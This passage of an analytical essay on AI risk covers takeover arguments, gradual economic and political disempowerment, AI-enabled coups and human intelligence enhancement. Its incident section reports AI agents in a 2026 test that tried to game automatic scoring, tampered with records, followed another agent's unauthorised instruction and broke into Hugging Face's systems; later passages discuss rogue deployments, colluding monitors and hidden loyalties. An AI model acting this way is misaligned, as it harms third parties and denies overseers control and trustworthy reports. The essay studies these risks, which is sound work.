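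Gallow and Thorstad make a good case against the claim that nearly any goal would lead to a takeover. A narrower danger remains, because companies do not choose goals at random. They train systems to finish long and difficult jobs, for which money, information and access to computers are often useful, so training could teach a system to acquire them. Training can also teach restraint. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little, partly because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring. Gallow recommends less speculation and more careful observation.

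### What the agents did in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, and many began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

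The agents were seeking a limited kind of power, since they took access to other computers without permission and that access was useful for their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the group. One agent hesitated over an action it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to approve it, posted a message telling it to. These events are a good reason to raise Carlsmith's probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive.

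They also fit Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity. No one reported an attempt to gain lasting control over people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, despite their many attempts to fool the scoring and tamper with records. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part, and others got in each other's way. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring never ran the check they were trying to defeat.

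The test conditions made such behaviour more likely, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with the usual ChatGPT software and instructions, the tendency to break into infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower. It also found that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own figures, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards.

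People also performed poorly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Agents kept working their way through OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and OpenAI did not connect them with the Hugging Face breach until the next day.

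Even the independent evidence has limits. METR and Greenblatt studied mainly one week of activity, had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. METR was satisfied that any removals important to its conclusions were noted in the report.

Anthropic's models also broke out of tests, as OpenAI's had. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency.

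Months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes that report's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". OpenAI's agents operated outside anyone's control for days, but the incident did not meet the rest of the definition, because the company stopped them once it noticed and locked away the main model involved.

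A future system might be harder to stop. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission), but could not make them very resistant to discovery and removal. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

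### Whether people could resist

Carlsmith puts a 40% chance on humans permanently losing power once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. An AI system might earn or steal money, pay people or threaten them into working for it, influence politics, develop new technology or, at the extreme, use weapons. It could also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling services people wanted. Copies of one system could coordinate better than a human group and survive on backup computers after people had destroyed the original. Diseases would not affect them, and threats of nuclear retaliation would work badly because the copies would have no fixed location.

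People would also have advantages. They built the world's infrastructure for their own use, and even a highly capable AI would need laboratories, workers and time to turn a design into a weapon. Grace doubts that AI would be superior enough to defeat people equipped with other AI tools. She adds that the usual argument would also predict a takeover by corporations, which are more capable than any individual and have goals of their own, yet they have not taken over. Carlsmith replies that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values partly guide them, and that neither restraint would apply to a corporation staffed entirely by AI.

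Smaller failures should also give people a chance to respond. Carlsmith expects product recalls, new laws and possibly international bans after serious incidents. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, and most countries have avoided human cloning. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing some training and adding monitoring. But safer systems may cost more or do less, in which case careful companies will lose business to reckless ones. Repairs could also hide a fault without fixing it.

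A takeover would be sudden only if people lost this chance to learn. Automated AI research might raise ability so quickly that people could not recover from the first serious failure. Or systems with long-term aims might behave well for years because rebellion was too risky, then rebel once another crisis had weakened human institutions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI may become harder to control than earlier technology even if its effects are gradual at first. People could also lose control slowly, without any rebellion.

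Many AI systems might keep each other in check. If three monitors each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only one in a thousand. If they shared a blind spot because they had learned from the same data, all three could still miss one in ten. In the July attack, agents from separate tests worked together against the rules, though a few acted to stop others from transferring private data. Systems from rival companies might be less likely to collude, but people could end up with no power even if AI systems kept each other in check.

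### When a few people use AI to seize power

Carlsmith's estimate excludes cases in which AI systems obey owners who want to rule. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined this danger in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. They thought that the most likely plotters were the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

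Even dictators now depend on other people, as *AI-enabled coups* points out. They need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse. AI systems that could do the same jobs might obey only the person at the top. Someone involved in training them could also give them a secret loyalty, so that an army would deploy them without knowing they would later turn against it. And a few people inside a company or government might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, which would give them an advantage no earlier plotters had.

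Almost everyone would lose control in such a coup, but it is not strictly an AI takeover, because some people would still be in control. Progress in alignment could increase the danger, since plotters need AI that obeys them reliably. Even if enhanced researchers solved alignment, the danger would remain, and some of them might join the plotters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour other protections, including training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

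A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, because they could not easily ask other people to supervise it while overthrowing those people's government. An AI that handed over the power would be aligned, at least with the plotters, but one with other aims would have only a handful of people left to overcome.

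## Losing control of the economy and the state by degrees

People could lose control by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI, even if nobody plots a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, military service and attention. If AI supplies these more cheaply, institutions lose a strong reason to treat people well. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, even if each one did exactly what its owner asked.

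People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by being needed. A government that ruins its taxpayers runs out of money, and an employer who mistreats skilled staff loses them. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because societies have always needed them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep formal authority, but no longer affect where civilisation is heading. This loss of influence becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic way to regain it.

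### Work and spending

Kulveit and colleagues put pay for work at about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending at about 70%. Companies therefore earn most of their money by making things people want, and people can afford those things mainly because they work. If AI did the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

Earlier machines did not have this effect because each one automated a narrow job. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate, and general AI could make that decision too.

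Competition could push companies to let AI choose suppliers and set prices without a manager's approval. Employers also pay taxes on human labour and follow rules on hours and safety, few of which apply to software. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do legal research has less reason to spend years learning it, and a law firm has less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more attractive.

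People could begin to lose control while they still do much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people working without AI will first have to compete with people who use it. If people using AI produce work that reflects human values less well but outsells everyone else's, important work will gradually reflect less of what people care about.

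Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and electricity.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, governments would have less reason to do either. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on protesters, and AI surveillance might identify the organisers before a protest began. Ministers could still sign every law while relying on AI to draft and explain it.

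Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states with little incentive to look after their people, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for free healthcare and many government jobs. Their citizens have little say in government but mostly live in reasonable comfort, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

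Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions may survive a large government income that does not depend on citizens' work. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to staff its hospitals and army, so it has never faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Position* concludes that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to do so.

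### Ideas that no longer need people

Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that badly harmed the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them, which limited how destructive a culture could become. AI can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so a harmful belief might one day spread even with too few human followers to sustain it. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most addictive ones long before people learned to resist them.

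Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example shows a pattern passing from one model to another, but Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it entertaining.

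If people still had most of the money, their spending could determine which cultural products were profitable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, argues that people who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This reply is reasonable as long as people can recognise the harm in time and keep enough income to remain the main customers.

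### How one loss leads to another

People might use one institution to repair another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic problem has become one of keeping the government acting in citizens' interests.

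Companies would also try to influence the government. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with far more money and more persuasive tools. If they succeeded, weaker rules would let them earn more, which would pay for more lobbying. If many voters grew fond of AI companions, they could become more willing to give AI legal rights, including the right to own property.

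These effects do not have to reinforce each other. Mass unemployment could make voters demand high taxes on AI, and harmful AI companions could make people more cautious. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while many jobs still needed people, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

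### How quickly the balance could shift

A simple calculation shows how a slow change can become a large one. Let s be the share of all resources that AI directs at the start. If those resources grow by 20% a year and the rest by 2%, AI's share after t years is:

share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s) / s) × (1.02 / 1.20)^t)

Starting from 1%, AI's share would be only 9% after 14 years, but it would pass 50% after about 28 years and reach 83% after about 38. Starting from 5%, it would pass 50% after about 18 years. Voters who waited until the change was obvious would have used up much of the time they had to respond.

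Both growth rates are assumptions. If AI-directed resources grew by 10% a year instead, their share of the total would take 61 years to rise from 1% to half. Nobody has measured the starting share either, partly because it is unclear what counts as directing a resource. For example, a pension fund that lets software choose stocks within limits set by its trustees has given up some decisions and kept others.

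AI could direct resources that people still own, just as a fund manager invests other people's savings and the gains belong to the savers. In the calculation, the resources that people direct themselves grow by 74% in the 28 years before AI's share passes half. People could be much richer by then, especially if they also owned what AI directed.

### Wages when machines can do the work

Economists have studied the worker's side of this in more detail. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all human work as a collection of small tasks, some much harder to automate than others. Let F be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of work the available machines could do, and L the amount people could do. While workers are scarce, the model implies:

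wage / cost of a machine doing the same amount of work = ((1 − F) / F × K / L)^(1/σ)

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Korinek and Suh assume it is below 1, because most products need several tasks. Extra machines raise wages, since the remaining tasks still need people. But as F rises, there are too few of those tasks to keep everyone busy. Once the formula gives 1, people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and they earn no more than a machine would cost.

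The table applies the model to an economy whose machines could do nine times as much work as its people, with σ at 0.5. Output and wages are both 1 before automation.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 75% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Automation first quadruples wages, then takes all of that gain away, so rising wages are poor evidence that wages will keep rising. Wages start to fall well before machines can do every task. Building more machines delays the fall. If machines could do 99 times as much work as people, wages would not fall to the cost of a machine until 99% of tasks could be automated. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the building of machines, which workers lose if machines can eventually do every task.

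In their simulations, wages rise indefinitely if the hardest tasks are hard enough and automation continues at its historical pace. If machines can do everything within 5 or 20 years, output grows much faster but wages collapse. In another simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation but later recover because some tasks remain too hard for machines. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the same work and stresses that very fast automation can lower wages even if it is never complete.

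People might also choose to keep some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough such "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines could do all the work. Scarce minerals or land would hurt workers by holding back growth.

### Who would own the machines

Falling wages do not make people poorer if they own the machines. In the last row of the table, output is ten times its original level and nine tenths of it goes to machine owners. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, each person would have ten times their original income. In *Machine Intelligence and Capital*, Christiano gives a reason to expect the income to reach owners. He argues that machines, unlike workers, are likely to be things their producers can own and control. This is the strongest reason to doubt that people as a whole would lose their economic power.

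The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accept much of this argument but expect extreme inequality. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they explain why such inequality has not happened already. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated equipment, each new piece earned less and workers became more valuable. Owners of capital have usually received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. If robots could use the hammers, extra equipment would keep earning money without more workers, and the owners' share would approach 100%.

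Few people own much of the kind of capital that would benefit. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half hold 1%. Poorer families who own anything mostly own part of a house, which contributes nothing to automated production. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so small investors cannot buy into them directly. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) argues that automation increases inequality by raising the income from wealth.

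The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise it to around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The rich would probably save more and earn higher returns, which would increase inequality further.

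One proposal is heavy, progressive taxes on capital. Redistribution would be easier than now in one way, because society would no longer need high pay to encourage hard work. But owners could move their investments abroad very quickly. If investments return 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. At a return of 100%, it takes a year. The taxes would therefore need an international agreement that every country would have a strong incentive to break.

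### Whether the owners would keep control

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. They could have used their wealth to buy the factories and railways, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, often peacefully. The new fortunes went mainly to people who understood the new industries, and landowners could not tell which businesses to back. Millidge expects human investors to have the same difficulty in an economy of AI businesses.

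Even small losses to newcomers compound. If existing owners lost 1% of their share in each round of investment, they would have half of their original share after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value, and losing half of their share in each round would leave them with under 1% of the original after seven. People might still live much better than they do now, since a tiny share of an enormous economy could be worth a great deal.

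One weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats could own property, while AI systems cannot. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no competitive pressure to change this, because an owner who lets AI run a business without supervision can compete just as well as an AI that owns itself. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages, or companies could make new copies so cheaply that competition might push wages down to the cost of running the systems. Millidge himself sees little economic reason to build fully independent AI systems, though he thinks they could result from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy.

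His argument about management is harder to dismiss. Shareholders already know little about what happens inside the companies they own, and executives use this to get their way. An AI that ran a company would know far more than its owners and act much faster. The owners might keep the legal power to replace it but be unable to judge when they should.

If engineers had solved alignment, a shareholder or president could also ask a truthful AI system whether they were losing control and what to do about it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that only a few countries and companies would lead in AI, so the dozens of people in charge could agree on limits if their AI advisers warned them of disaster. It estimates that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That estimate is a guess,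 but the reasoning is good, because people with capable and loyal advisers should be able to notice a threat to their own position.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, conceded that solving alignment might be enough. He still worried that competition at many levels would make races to the bottom hard to avoid, even for companies whose advisers recommended restraint. Some customers might also prefer an AI that flatters them to one that gives unwelcome warnings.

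Losing control slowly would give people more time to respond than a sudden takeover would. They could study the problem as it developed and use better AI to fix it. But they would have to act while they still had influence, which may be when the economy is growing fastest and the case for interfering looks weakest.

Aligned AI does much less for people who own nothing than for owners. *By Default Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour would reduce society's incentives to care about people and entrench existing powers further. AI systems that obey their owners and protect their position would also protect it against everyone else. It is therefore more likely that most people will lose their influence to a small group than that the whole species will lose it to machines.

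Property rights might not protect the small group forever either. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated and false assumptions. One relevant assumption is that courts and police will keep enforcing the claims of owners who contribute nothing to production. Courts and police do this now for children and pensioners who own shares, but those people live among workers and voters who want the same protection.

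Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power even if nobody needed their work, because many of them could cause serious damage, for example with engineered viruses. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied beneath the essay that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared its citizens would also have a motive to watch them more closely or reduce their numbers. The reply is convincing, and a democracy would hardly be safe if it depended on the threat of plague.

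### What the economy shows so far

Companies have adopted AI quickly but have not yet shown that they can operate without people. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. A firm counts as a user whether AI writes one advertisement or runs a department, so the share is a poor measure of how many decisions people have handed over to AI.

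Young workers may already be losing jobs to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large American payroll provider to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Older workers in the same jobs had seen no such fall. This fits the idea that AI replaces beginners first, though excess hiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the higher interest rates that followed may also have contributed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in 11 exposed occupations.

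Companies' profits had changed less than their use of AI. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 39% of respondents said that AI had affected their company's operating profit at all, and most of those attributed less than 5% of profit to it. These are managers' own estimates, and all three kinds of evidence predate the most capable agents of 2026. The pattern in the software industry was similar in 2026, however, as developers wrote far more code but total use of new apps did not increase.

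The share of income going to capital has also risen, reaching 44% in American businesses outside farming. Much of that rise came before companies used modern AI, so it is weak evidence that AI is automating work. The evidence would be stronger if the share kept rising while employment fell in jobs exposed to AI, especially if it fell among experienced workers too.

### Whether enhanced workers would keep their place

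Enhanced workers would be more productive, but each would take about 20 years to raise, while a company can copy a trained model immediately. In the calculation that starts from 1%, AI would direct 21% of all resources by the time a child born at the start turned 20.

Greater ability would also earn little once machines could do every task. Someone whose enhancements tripled their output might earn three times the ordinary wage, but the ordinary wage would depend on what a machine cost, and machines would keep getting better. Trammell and Patel expect income to depend less and less on differences in genes and upbringing, so that who is rich would come down to inherited wealth. Parents would then have less financial reason to pay for enhancement, just as students would have less reason to train for jobs they expected to disappear.

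Enhanced people might be more useful as lawmakers or economists. Millidge thinks the transition could last many decades or even centuries, long enough for several generations to grow up. Unusually able people might be better at designing a tax that capital cannot escape, or a way for citizens to check what AI is doing inside a ministry. They would still have to persuade governments and companies that profit from the existing arrangements. Billions of workers have bargaining power today because employers and governments need them, and a few thousand enhanced people could not restore that power once it was lost.

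## Slowing AI so that enhanced people can help

Some advocates of enhancement want enhanced people to be at work before general AI arrives. Governments would delay general AI while scientists sped up enhancement, and the enhanced people would then decide whether and how to build more capable machines.

### Choosing which technology comes first

Nick Bostrom proposed the general idea in a 2002 paper and called it differential technological development. He doubted that any ban could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and sometimes which comes first. He wanted them to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example by promoting vaccines while delaying biological weapons.

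In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) quotes the passage in which Bostrom counted intelligence augmentation among the protective technologies because it would make people smarter, individually and collectively. Bostrom also included superintelligence, which he thought could advise on policy and shorten the period in which people had no defence against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. In 2002 more people were worrying publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and he wonders how much such judgements simply reflect the fears of the time.

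Brain implants divide people in the same way. Some people have told Nielsen that implants are obviously protective because they might put people on a more equal footing with AI, and others that implants are obviously dangerous because companies or governments could use them to influence people's minds. He recommends that several independent groups regularly assess such technologies. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. House locks won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having, and public opposition has plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

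Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the best-known current version of the proposal in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, they propose halting AI research and augmenting people. They say augmented people could not match a superintelligence but might help humanity find "a way out". As Tsvi Benson-Tilsen understands it, Yudkowsky mainly hopes that very intelligent people would solve alignment during the delay, which could not last for ever.

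### Why more intelligence might lower the risk

Benson-Tilsen gives his own reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. The shortest is the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to expose a bias towards keeping things as they are. Benson-Tilsen argues that the danger from AI would not fall if people became less intelligent, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the danger.

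Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't a proof, and his first answer is open to doubt. He assumes that general AI would kill everyone unless someone had solved alignment first. On that assumption, a less intelligent population might survive longer, because it couldn't lose control of general AI if nobody were clever enough to build it.

Benson-Tilsen's argument about ideas is stronger. He thinks an AI that causes havoc is much easier to make than one that benefits people. He compares this to surgery, where anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build general AI can also learn from many failures, whereas those trying to make it safe may get only one attempt, so they would need to understand the problem in advance. He says nobody yet knows how to align general AI or how to persuade almost everyone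 not to build it for a century. If solving either problem takes a difficult idea, abler people are more likely to find it.

Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive to build general AI, because companies would find the gamble harder to justify in public if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing. But this would weaken the public case for AI more than the commercial one. Companies would still want workers that, unlike enhanced people, they can copy and run all night, and a government that fears a rival's AI would still fear it.

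Benson-Tilsen expects more capable researchers to recognise the danger sooner, just as someone who understands exponential growth takes the first thousand cases of a pandemic seriously. If most of the people who were clearly the smartest in the field said that nobody should build general AI, others would find it harder to continue building it. He also thinks widely available enhancement would strengthen the majority who don't want anyone to take the risk. That depends on the majority using enhancement, but most adults alive during the transition would have been born too early for any embryo method.

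When critics object that society already steers clever people into AI research, he replies that correcting this is itself a hard problem and may need cleverer people. He gives a similar answer to those who say the world needs wisdom more than IQ. These replies show that enhanced people would have useful work to do, but not that they would choose to do it or finish it before the extra AI research caused harm.

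### How it could raise the risk

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen deliberately looks for reasons to change his mind. He divides AI research into "red" research, which applies enormous computing power to ideas that have already shown promise, and "blue" research, which looks for new ideas, often with ordinary computers. Enhancement would probably speed up blue research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a large data centre but not a few people talking about mathematics.

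Enhancement would also help red research in other ways. AI companies have the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people, and they already attract talented staff despite years of warnings. The companies might also work faster for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them. A government might speed up AI development if a rival country had an enhancement programme and would not share it. They could start doing so before any enhanced child had grown up, so enhancement could bring general AI closer just by looking likely to succeed.

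Regulation would gain less from enhanced people, because passing a law depends on explaining the danger to many people, giving them time to absorb it and negotiating with opponents, and most of these people would be unenhanced adults. Benson-Tilsen also answers his own reversal test by arguing that existing institutions have adapted to people of roughly today's abilities. Even if no particular level of intelligence is best, a rapid change could therefore leave those institutions less able to control dangerous research.

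Enhancement would not change whether general AI or alignment comes first if it sped up both equally. Suppose that, at today's pace, general AI needs 30 more years of research and alignment needs 45. Doubling both speeds cuts these to 15 and 22.5 years. General AI still comes first, and governments have only half as long to respond. To reverse the order, enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than 1.5 times as much as AI development.

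The same example shows why the proposal combines enhancement with a delay. Without enhancement, governments would have to hold general AI back for 15 years to let alignment catch up. If enhancement doubled the speed of both kinds of research, general AI would still arrive first without a delay, but the delay needed would fall to seven and a half years.

Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect enhanced people to help alignment less than they help AI development. AI developers can test an idea on a working system, combine it with other ideas and divide the work among many people. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why an approach cannot work, and each researcher has to understand most of those results to know where to look. Alignment work may also need patience, humility and the ability to spot flaws in one's own reasoning, which are only loosely related to IQ.

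He concludes that alignment would benefit most from a few extremely able people, while AI development would also benefit from making many people somewhat cleverer. This counts against the embryo selection now on sale, whose small gains would produce competent engineers far more often than exceptional theorists.

A reader pointed to evidence that high intelligence may not motivate people to work on the dangers of AI. About 11 million people would have IQs above 145 if the whole world had the average and spread of the usual IQ scale, yet almost none of them work on the problem. Other readers thought 11 million was too high, and estimates in the discussion went as low as one million, but the point holds even at that figure. If one in a thousand enhanced people chose to work on alignment, a group of 5,000 would supply five researchers.

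An enhancement programme would therefore need some way to interest its children in the problem. Benson-Tilsen does not assume that it could select for good character, because he expects society to insist on open access. He also gives reasons enhanced people might be reckless. Their parents might be unusually willing to ignore warnings, hostile treatment might embitter them, and being the cleverest people around might make them overconfident. He worries that higher IQ without more wisdom could be dangerous, much as a three-year-old would be with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

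### How hard alignment would have to be

In listing the dangers, Benson-Tilsen assumes that alignment is extremely difficult and that research bringing general AI closer is therefore bad. If ordinary researchers could solve alignment in a few years, they would not need to wait for enhanced people to help, and faster AI research might be welcome. If even enhanced people could not solve alignment, they could help only by preventing general AI or reducing the demand for it.

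Let u be the chance that unenhanced people solve alignment in time, and s the chance that enhanced people would succeed if unenhanced people were going to fail. Then:

increase in the chance of success = (1 − u) × s

Today's researchers might have a 90% chance of solving alignment, and enhanced people an 80% chance of solving it if those researchers fail. Enhanced people would then add 8 percentage points to the overall chance of success. If alignment is harder, and the two chances are 30% and 50%, they add 35 points. If it is nearly impossible, and the chances are 1% and 5%, they add about 5 points. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when alignment is too hard for today's researchers but within reach of abler ones. These figures assume that the enhanced people are ready in time and want to help.

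The other arguments depend on alignment in different ways. Weakening the motive to build AI helps only if AI is dangerous, since otherwise it delays useful technology. The argument that cleverer researchers would refuse to build general AI assumes that there is a real danger for them to discover. If alignment turned out to be easy, enhanced people could still help prevent coups or the gradual loss of political power, but this would depend more on their influence than on their technical ability.

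### Whether enhanced people would be safer than AI

Beren Millidge thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. A society that relied on millions of much cleverer people would have to trust them to look after everyone else. People want status, pleasure and power, and some are good at deceiving others. Great wealth or power also tends to change people for the worse. AI developers, by contrast, don't have to start from motives they know to be selfish.

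Developers also have much more control over an AI system than anyone has over a person. They choose its training data and can read some of its reasoning without the system detecting it. They can pause it, restore an earlier version, run copies through different tests and retrain it if they dislike the result. Once they have a system that behaves well, they can copy it exactly. Every enhanced person would be different, and geneticists would have to wait about 20 years to see how each attempt turned out. Millidge asks what anyone could ethically do if a tenth of a group of enhanced people grew up to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take power.

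He also denies that humans have special access to human values. He thinks the values people most want AI to have are largely cultural and pass between people through language, so a language model can learn them too. Human values have also changed so much over the centuries that earlier societies might regard ours as a moral failure, and enhanced people's values could drift just as far.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues that a somewhat modified human would probably have values somewhat similar to other people's. Parents and teachers have long experience raising children, and an enhanced child would grow up among existing families, schools and laws. Most people already think it very wrong to kill or rob others, even strangers. Enhanced people would also need the same air, food and temperatures as everyone else, so they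 would have less reason than machines to make the world uninhabitable.

Slow growth is important to this reply. Each generation would take decades, which would give voters and governments time to respond, and brain size would limit how far abilities could rise. The enhanced people would belong to many families and countries, and no single company would control them. A reader added that a group could tolerate a few psychopaths because its other members could restrain them, whereas one careless company could make many copies of a dangerous AI system.

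Millidge is right that developers can inspect and correct AI more easily, but being able to inspect a system does not ensure that anyone will act on what they find. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in July 2026 that their attack was probably unauthorised, but it went ahead. Millidge's comparison also sets a high standard for humans. Societies have never aligned every citizen, and they survive partly because no one can make a million copies of themselves.

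The argument from similarity is less convincing for extreme enhancement. A person with an IQ of 150 would resemble people who already exist, but Millidge is considering scores of 300 or more, and nobody knows what such a person would value. The reply also treats the survival of humanity as a good in itself. In its example, enhanced people kill everyone else to make room for factories, which it calls very bad but still "a human future". That will be little comfort to people who mainly want themselves and their children to live.

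Millidge worries about a society that produces millions of enhanced people a year, while the alignment proposal might need only a few thousand. A group that small could not dominate the economy by numbers. But if its members designed the first superintelligence, they could have more power than any government, so other people would still need a way to check their work.

### Consent, access and eugenics

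An embryo cannot consent, so its parents have to decide. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 2001 that people whose parents had chosen their genes might not feel that their lives were entirely their own. Defenders of enhancement usually answer that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. A child born through embryo selection would otherwise not have existed, so it is hard to claim that the choice harmed them. This argument is weaker for editing, because the same embryo could have grown up without the edits and any damage they caused.

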